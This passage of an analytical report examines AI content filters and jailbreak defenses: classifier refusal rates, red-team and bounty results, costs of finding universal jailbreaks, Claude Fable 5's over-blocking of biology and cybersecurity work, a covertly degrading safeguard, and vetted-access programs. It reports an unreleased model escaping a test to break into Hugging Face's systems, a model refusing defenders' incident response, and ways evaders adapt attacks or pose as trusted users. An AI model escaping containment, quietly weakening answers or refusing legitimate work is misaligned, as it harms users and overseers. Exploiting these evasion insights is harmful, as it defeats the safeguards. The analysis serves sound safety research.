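The final design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured the design's refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It used a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system judges requests without acting on them. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic and would have refused all of it if used alone, while the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

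Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 classifiers. In the table's fairer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues set its thresholds the same way as the exchange classifier's. Most of the drop therefore did not come from the probe or the two stages. Their main benefit was that the filter needed much less computation, without an obvious loss of robustness.

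Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but one discovery is too few to rank the designs. If the final design were exactly as weak as the two-stage one, and discoveries came at random, a team making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%.

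The results for the two-stage design also depended heavily on who tested it. No participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Tests of other filters

Researchers outside the large AI companies have tested filters that anyone can use. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published attacks against seven models and six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every attack was caught by at least one filter.

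This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in a separate test. Llama Guard did much better, catching 96% of plainly worded harmful requests and flagging 6% of harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, caught 99% and flagged 14%. These false positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, since the harmless requests were deliberately close to forbidden ones, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved.

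The attacks in the main test were not designed to get past filters, so Xin and colleagues also adapted one of them to take OpenAI's moderation filter into account. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The adapted attack needed 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort of jailbreaking, but an automated attack can easily run an extra round or two. A filter's performance against old attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance against someone who can practice on it.

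### Cheap tests come first

OpenAI also screens in stages. It describes the first stage for biology as "a fast, topical classifier model" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues), which determines only whether the content is about biology. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a second model then reasons about whether the response breaks the rules and blocks it if so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another layer of classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. NeuralTrust says that when one of these flags something suspicious, the system pauses the answer until another check determines whether to continue.

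A topic test sends every harmless biology question to the second stage, which then needs more compute. But to get past it, an evader has to disguise the subject of a request as well as its purpose. Anthropic's probe tests for harm directly and so passes on less traffic, but anything the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier.

Both companies therefore start with tests that use little compute, as one would predict from China's filters. This only weakly supports the comparison with censorship, because engineers in many fields run a quick screen before they inspect closely. The prediction that the first test would be crude was also wrong, since Anthropic's probe is nearly as accurate as a classifier that uses much more compute. Anthropic can do this because it runs the model that has to interpret a disguised request, whereas a censor has no access to the computer at the far end of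 a disguised connection.

There is little public evidence on whether evaders concentrate on the first stage, as the developers of Shadowsocks did. There is more evidence for the prediction that subjects outside the filters' focus would get little protection. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking a model took five hours of work for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some safeguards cover only one category of request, and that categories with few harmless uses may be easier to defend.

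### The price of an attack

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen sharply for the best-defended ones. Finding a biology jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, so the improvement seems to come from the work companies put into their safeguards.

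In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute could still develop some universal jailbreaks within hours. It needed six hours for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for biology, where companies may have stronger defenses. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

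Defense costs far more than a few hours of an expert's time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. However, the company can spread the expense over all its customers, and fixing a jailbreak stops it from working for every attacker who relied on it. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but OpenAI acknowledges that they can also interfere with customers' harmless work.

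For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Developing an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

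### Public and private jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 resisted FAR.AI's toolkit of known techniques, although the UK institute's experts had broken its cyber safeguards within hours. This fits the prediction that filters would stop public bypasses and miss many private ones. The two tests are not directly comparable, because OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that the institute reported before launch, and FAR.AI published its results later. But the institute's biology tests show the same pattern, since the jailbreak that used a publicly known weakness took 10 minutes and the one that had to be new took more than seven hours.

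AI companies look for public jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and has prepared several ways to respond quickly. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and retests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests of whether jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods still work on the new model. It is less clear how long such fixes take, so the prediction that popular jailbreaks would fail within days or weeks remains untested.

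The companies also learn about private bypasses from people who report them. The censorship record gave little reason to expect this, because circumvention developers had no reason to help China find their bridges. Anthropic offers rewards for universal jailbreaks, and Davies describes how the UK institute found attacks, reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked with both companies to fix them. But somebody who wants to build a weapon has no reason to report a working jailbreak, so rewards will mostly reveal what well-meaning researchers can find.

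Fixing reported jailbreaks helps against unreported ones only if the fixes also work on them. According to Penligent, the UK institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover methods similar to those OpenAI had just fixed. OpenAI has since tried to make the model itself refuse more reliably. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra still refused at a high rate. This suggests the training gives some protection against jailbreaks the company has never seen, at least when another AI model writes them.

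## The filters on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it extended its classifiers from a narrow set of weapons questions to most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Over the next six months, researchers, customers and the US government criticized these filters, mostly in public.

Vetted organizations received the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed. Anthropic expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get at these abilities through Fable, so it set the filters to block too much rather than too little. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Its earlier classifiers had refused 0.05% of traffic, but that figure isn't directly comparable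 because one session can contain many requests.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. SC Media reports that an automated attacker, which had 400 turns and could restart when blocked, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Most of its tasks were simple. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)."

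Within days, a well-known jailbreaker claimed success and published what looked like forbidden answers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, agreed that someone had bypassed the restriction. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable and the rest contained only public information. It also said the jailbreaker had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak, since Anthropic counts only those that give meaningful help with something dangerous.

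Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, tested previously known jailbreaks on successive models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the model went offline before testing was finished, but the drop fits the prediction that filters would stop most public bypasses.

### The export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality. China had faced a similar all-or-nothing choice with GitHub. In Anthropic's case, the collateral damage included every American customer,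 although the order did not target them.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement, quoted by Willison, called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak."

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behavior in the report and said it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a single filter aimed at one technique had ended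 an 18-day standoff. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The repair took less than three weeks, about as fast as the record of China and Tor suggested companies would fix a known bypass. But Anthropic's best product was offline and a government was waiting, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary repairs. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

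### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit demonstration could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. It would prefer to allow low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but the filter blocks many of them as a safety margin. It intends to allow benign uses, such as debugging, but the filter blocks some of these too.

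Besides catching ambiguous requests, the margin helps protect against jailbreaks. If the filter blocked only dangerous requests, any trick that got slightly past it would produce something dangerous. With a wide margin, a weak jailbreak yields only low-risk material, and the company may have time to notice it before anyone finds a stronger one. The drawback is that the filter also blocks users' harmless requests when they fall inside the margin.

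The discovery of the vulnerabilities fits Anthropic's account of a minor jailbreak. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development as a high-risk use, no matter how many other models can write the same code. Anthropic also did not describe how much its testers told the weaker models about where to look, and a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the right part of a program. The comparison also does not show what else the technique might have produced with more work. However, Amazon and the government took part in the review, and the government withdrew its order, so the evidence suggests that the harm was low.

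### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to find its level.

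| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or speeds experts up | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works in one or two tries with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
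| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

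If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would also be rated CJS-0. The rating depends on which other models the assessors treat as available, and a company and a government could disagree about that. A jailbreak's rating will also fall whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker filters.

A censor can usually ignore one reader who gets past it. But one request that gets past an AI filter might produce a working exploit for software that runs on millions of computers, and the attacker could reuse it without going back to the model. Assessors using the draft scale can therefore raise the level if a single output is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow and unreliable, but they can never lower it.

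The discoverability axis is closer to how a censor thinks, because it rates a technique as less serious when few people can obtain it. That makes sense for ordinary crime but is less convincing for a hostile state, which could fund months of specialist work and would keep the result secret.

### Biology blocked by default

At first, Anthropic made little attempt to separate harmless biology requests from dangerous ones. It has explained that the two can look alike, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected a precise filter to take weeks or months longer to build, and preferred to release the model with nearly all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it in the meantime.

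*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's filter blocked 43 (36%).

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

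One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. An error like that can halt a longer automated job.

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. The filter blocked 72% of the questions in the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine, and none in the other four. The most striking result is that it blocked more questions in school biology than in virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The computer security filter blocked nothing, probably because it is designed to detect attempts to do something rather than questions about facts.

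On August 7, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules that define permitted content, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

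In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. Its later *Made with Fable 5.1* instead presents the 85% as the fall in blocks on harmless elementary and medical questions. A filter can reduce its total blocks by letting through more of everything, but the later description implies that only mistaken blocks fell.

### Testers and defenders

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects complaints from researchers who compare AI models and could not easily tell what they were measuring. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models partway through.

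Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable's scores with and without the fallback, which show how much the fallback reduces the effect of false positives. On graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked ones and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures moved Fable from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was 0.22 percentage points, because few of those tasks involved a filtered subject.

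The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required every customer to let it keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic wanted these records partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and research on disguised traffic had suggested that such evidence would be valuable. But the requirement meant that Anthropic lost an independent test of its product.

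Security workers had a more urgent complaint. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group, describes an incident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the incident is not evidence against Fable in particular.

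Bianco argues that filters now burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. A few months earlier, the best commercial models were so much better that their refusals were worth putting up with, but downloadable models have since closed most of the gap. Default blocking seemed likely to provoke this response, in which users leave the filtered system instead of trying to get past the filter.

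Anthropic's list of benign uses already includes some of what Bianco wants, such as analyzing malware and responding to an attack. Blocks on that work are errors, and the company can reduce them with a better classifier. It deliberately blocks penetration testing and exploit development, where attackers and defenders differ in who they are and whose permission they have. The company therefore plans to keep blocking this work until it can restrict it to people it has vetted.

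### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable launched with one filter that worked without notifying users. It applied to requests for help developing other advanced AI models, because Anthropic feared that such help would speed up competitors whose safeguards might be weaker. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable would still answer these requests but less effectively, for example because the system had altered the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

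Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what someone asks or admit that it won't. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the system card. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as flagged biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had dropped the restriction altogether.

Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. WeChat doesn't tell users when it blocks a message, which probably discourages evasion by making the filter harder to probe.

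But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A programmer who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may unknowingly build on it. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the company would have had less information for improving the filter. And once customers knew that such a safeguard existed, they could suspect it whenever they got a poor answer.

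### Looser filters by November

With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. It expected the cybersecurity filter to intervene about 60% less often in Claude Code. Some of that reduction came from allowing a task the filter used to block, so not all of it reflects a more accurate filter. Some may also have come from removing the extra false alarms that the July classifier added. Requests for exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs still went to an Opus model.

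Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the successive reductions applied to the same mix of work, cybersecurity blocks would now be about 16% of their level in August (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). These figures are rough because the company measured the reductions in different ways.

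Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. For 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organizations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker assurance than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that was secret and hard to use might score below critical. FAR.AI's toolkit of known techniques did not produce a universal jailbreak, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026.

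### Who got the filters changed

Russia's experience with Telegram suggested that an AI filter's strictness would depend on who loses money when it overblocks. Several of Anthropic's changes fit that prediction. Its 30-day data retention rule troubled large companies, and Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. The cybersecurity filter interrupted programmers, who are probably among Anthropic's most valuable users, and Anthropic made it much less intrusive within five months.

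Billing is another reason for Anthropic to fix the biology filter first. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that customers don't pay for a request that the cybersecurity filter blocks before the answer begins. They do pay if the biology filter blocks it, and they pay separately for the weaker model's answer. Anthropic charges for these blocks to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive, and says it does so only in the categories with the fewest false positives. But a biologist whose harmless question is blocked by mistake is charged for it too.

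The July classifier does not fit the prediction. Anthropic made the filter stricter for programmers, who were paying customers, because the government had stopped it from selling the model to anyone. Chinese platforms face the same kind of pressure from the state. The prediction was based only on customers and competitors, and should have included a regulator that can close the service. Customers' complaints also cannot explain all of the later loosening, since Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the filters as its classifiers improved.

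The record of whitelists in Iran and Russia suggested that companies would block by default only on a few dangerous subjects, and that even there the block would shrink as they exempted valuable uses. Fable's biology filter did shrink. Within two months Anthropic had exempted everyday health and education, and it then began to exempt vetted life scientists. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research for everyone else.

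The restrictions have spread to other models. Opus 5 answers biology questions under the older, narrower safeguards. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology, and Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's. A biologist who switched to an Opus model to avoid Fable's filter may therefore meet a similar one after upgrading.

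## Vetted users and models without filters

Anthropic kept blocking penetration testing and exploit development on Fable because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. A company can avoid that problem by whitelisting the people who may ask, much as Iran whitelisted protocols and Russia whitelisted destinations. Whitelisting people only helps while the company's model can do something that other models can't, because anyone can download a capable model and run it without a filter.

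### Who gets in, and on what proof

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organizations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing partners were the first to receive Mythos 5.

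Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would eventually need such access, too many to choose one by one. It therefore expanded an existing program that had given security workers lighter filters on its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October, the expanded *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers, which also include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
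|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Even the top tier forbids extortion and denial-of-service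 attacks. Approved users may still run into mistaken blocks.

In biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos with filters designed for professional research. OpenAI has a restricted model, GPT-Rosalind. According to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI limits it to organizations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have strong safety oversight and control who can use it. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is monitored more strictly and covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier covers frontier biology.

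In OpenAI's own tests, an updated version of GPT-Rosalind did only modestly better than the general model GPT-5.5, scoring 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry and 63.2% against 55.8% on problems from real laboratory work. Approved users may therefore gain as much from safeguards suited to their work as from a better model.

### Asking who instead of what

The case for vetting users is strongest where nobody can judge the content. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) discusses AI tools that design proteins and other biological material. A filter can compare a new design with known pathogens, but a dangerous design may not resemble any of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be toxic or cause disease. The paper proposes copying the "know your customer" rules against money laundering, which require banks to check each customer's identity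 and then monitor their transactions.

Their proposal has three tiers. First, a researcher applies through a university, company or other institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and purpose. The institution could lose its access if it vouches for the wrong people. Second, the tool's provider screens the designs, but a match with a pathogen prompts a question instead of an automatic refusal. Third, the provider watches each account for activity that doesn't fit its declared purpose, and a person decides whether to suspend it. For example, a design resembling a flu protein would make sense from someone developing a flu vaccine, but would lead to a closer review if it came from someone who had signed up to study mitochondrial genomes.

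*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, proposes requiring more proof from users of riskier tools. Only tools at the lowest of four risk levels would be open to everyone. A developer that runs a tool on its own servers can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place, so it could ask for less proof than one that hands over the whole model.

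Both proposals assume that knowing who someone is helps predict what they intend to do. A check can confirm that someone works at a vaccine laboratory, but not what they plan to do there. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions already supervise their researchers, and that most biological designs are useless without laboratory work, which usually requires an institution. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where someone can use an exploit from a laptop at home.

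### Delay, privacy and exclusion

Vetting people takes time, and biologists shut out of Fable in June had to wait months for vetted access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* shows that by August the company had enrolled only the first participants in its program for them. In September, Anthropic still expected to open enrollment "soon". Life scientists could apply by November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

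Security workers have had an easier time. Helton writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that he was approved a few days after the filter blocked him, and the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports an approval within three hours. AppSec Santa inferred from early cases that applicants were approved because of public work tied to a particular organization, a criterion that favors people who already have a reputation.

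Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to Mythos by default, and people may review what the automatic monitors flag. This is awkward for a company with an unpublished drug or an unpatched security flaw. Exemptions are for organizations, so a freelance researcher is likely to give up more privacy than a bank.

Small and foreign users have the most trouble getting access. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI has since opened it to institutions worldwide, but its plan for academic laboratories still covers only American universities. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations.

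An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists factors that can lead the company to refuse an applicant, including the laws where the applicant operates, whether somebody could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic could therefore refuse an honest security firm because of the government it operates under.

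The two proposals differ on how much exclusion is acceptable. Carter and Butchello want criteria that any legitimate researcher can meet, even in unusual circumstances. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people with no institutional affiliation to use the most dangerous tools on their own, though an institution could sponsor such people.

Anthropic avoids some of these problems by selling the model's results instead of access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting someone steer the model directly. In Anthropic's code-scanning product, Mythos searches a customer's program and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and the customer can't ask it for an exploit. Glukhov and colleagues similarly suggest accepting only requests that fit an approved template. A list of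 flaws could still help an attacker who had a copy of someone else's code, although the attacker would have to write the exploit.

### Posing as a trusted user

China collected Tor's secret bridge addresses by posing as many ordinary applicants. Someone seeking an AI model without filters would instead pose as a trusted user. Tor could not ask applicants for identification without endangering them, so it rationed addresses. An AI company can ask for identification, but it has less room for mistakes, because an evader may need only one approved account, while the censor needed many false applicants to find most of the bridges. In 2011, Tor had the most success distributing addresses through personal connections, and having institutions vouch for their researchers is a more formal way to do the same thing.

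Borrowing an approved account may be easier than forging an application, because an identity check verifies who opened the account, not who is using it. Anthropic requires the access keys used by programs to expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow such keys. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for a separate program covering its general models, requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to pay for third-party claims if anyone uses their credentials in violation of the terms.

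An insider at a vaccine laboratory who wants to cause harm has genuine credentials and a declared purpose that would explain many dangerous requests. Anthropic requires organizations with Red Team Access to run background checks, and OpenAI's application covers separation of duties and a named person responsible for insider threats. These measures make misuse harder, but a first-time offender will pass a background check with a clean record. To catch that person, the AI company would have to notice a change in what they ask for.

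The research on disguised traffic predicted that companies would identify evaders more accurately by judging accounts over time, as long as accounts were hard to replace. The access programs are built to judge accounts this way, with stored records, monitoring and the power to withdraw access, which shows that the companies expect it to work. There are no public figures on how many misusers they have caught or how many honest users they have wrongly suspected, so the accuracy of this approach remains untested.

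Vetting also makes each flag less reliable, because it makes evaders rarer. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an evader, and a test catches 95% of evaders but wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. About 9% of the users it flags will be evaders. If vetting keeps out nine evaders in ten, that share falls to about 1%. The company then has far fewer evaders, but its reviewers will depend more on other evidence, such as whether the work fits the declared purpose.

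Verified identity makes some accounts hard to replace. A small testing firm that lost Red Team Access would need another company with a year-old registration and certified staff. An individual who lost Defense Access would need another person's ID and perhaps their face, which is a lower barrier for a criminal group with several members. An evader can also return if the AI company fails to connect the new applicant with the old one.

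Ordinary accounts remain cheap. Some groups train their own models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic says they often use thousands of fake accounts. This leaves little evidence on any one account, much as Snowflake's disposable proxies leave little on any one proxy. In September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from using one common distillation technique. It temporarily exempted existing accounts to avoid disrupting customers' software, so distillers with old accounts could keep using it.

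A banned user can also move to another company. Feldman and colleagues propose that providers share lists of the people and institutions they have excluded, as banks share information about suspicious customers. This would make any ban much more serious, including a mistaken one, which could cut an innocent scientist off from every participating provider.

### The gap that a filter protects

No shared list can stop someone from running an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Carter and Butchello note that anyone with the skill and computing power can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor this use or withdraw the model once people have copies. A filter on a hosted model can therefore restrict access only to capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks.

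Estimates of the gap depend on the task. There was apparently no gap for the flaws in the Amazon report, since Anthropic said weaker models could find them too, including Kimi K2.7, which has downloadable weights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The seven-month lead is over the trend for leading models, so the lead over downloadable models would be longer if those were already behind the trend.

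In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The early end of that range has just passed. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its lead was both dangerous and temporary, but its forecast is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

The leading models also keep improving. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% in November, up from 78.3% for the version released in September. So the gap between leading and downloadable models may last for years, even though the protection it gives against any particular ability is temporary. If downloadable models reach the level of Mythos Preview in 2027, attackers will then have the abilities Anthropic withheld in April 2026, however much better its newest model is.

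A temporary lead is still useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. That was the purpose of Glasswing, though Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A lead is less useful in biology, because defenders can't repair the human body like software, and a new vaccine or treatment may take years.

The gap in biology is also harder to define. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, but it made them with open-source design tools that anyone can use. The access program therefore withholds the model's skill with those tools. A less capable downloadable model, or a trained biologist, could supply some of that skill.

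### Evading the filter or switching models

Switching to another model is often the easiest response to a block. The error message Helton received suggested changing to an older Claude model if the refusals continued. Hugging Face's staff switched to a downloadable model when their usual one refused to help them respond to a break-in. Both cases involved defenders in a hurry, and attackers may choose differently.

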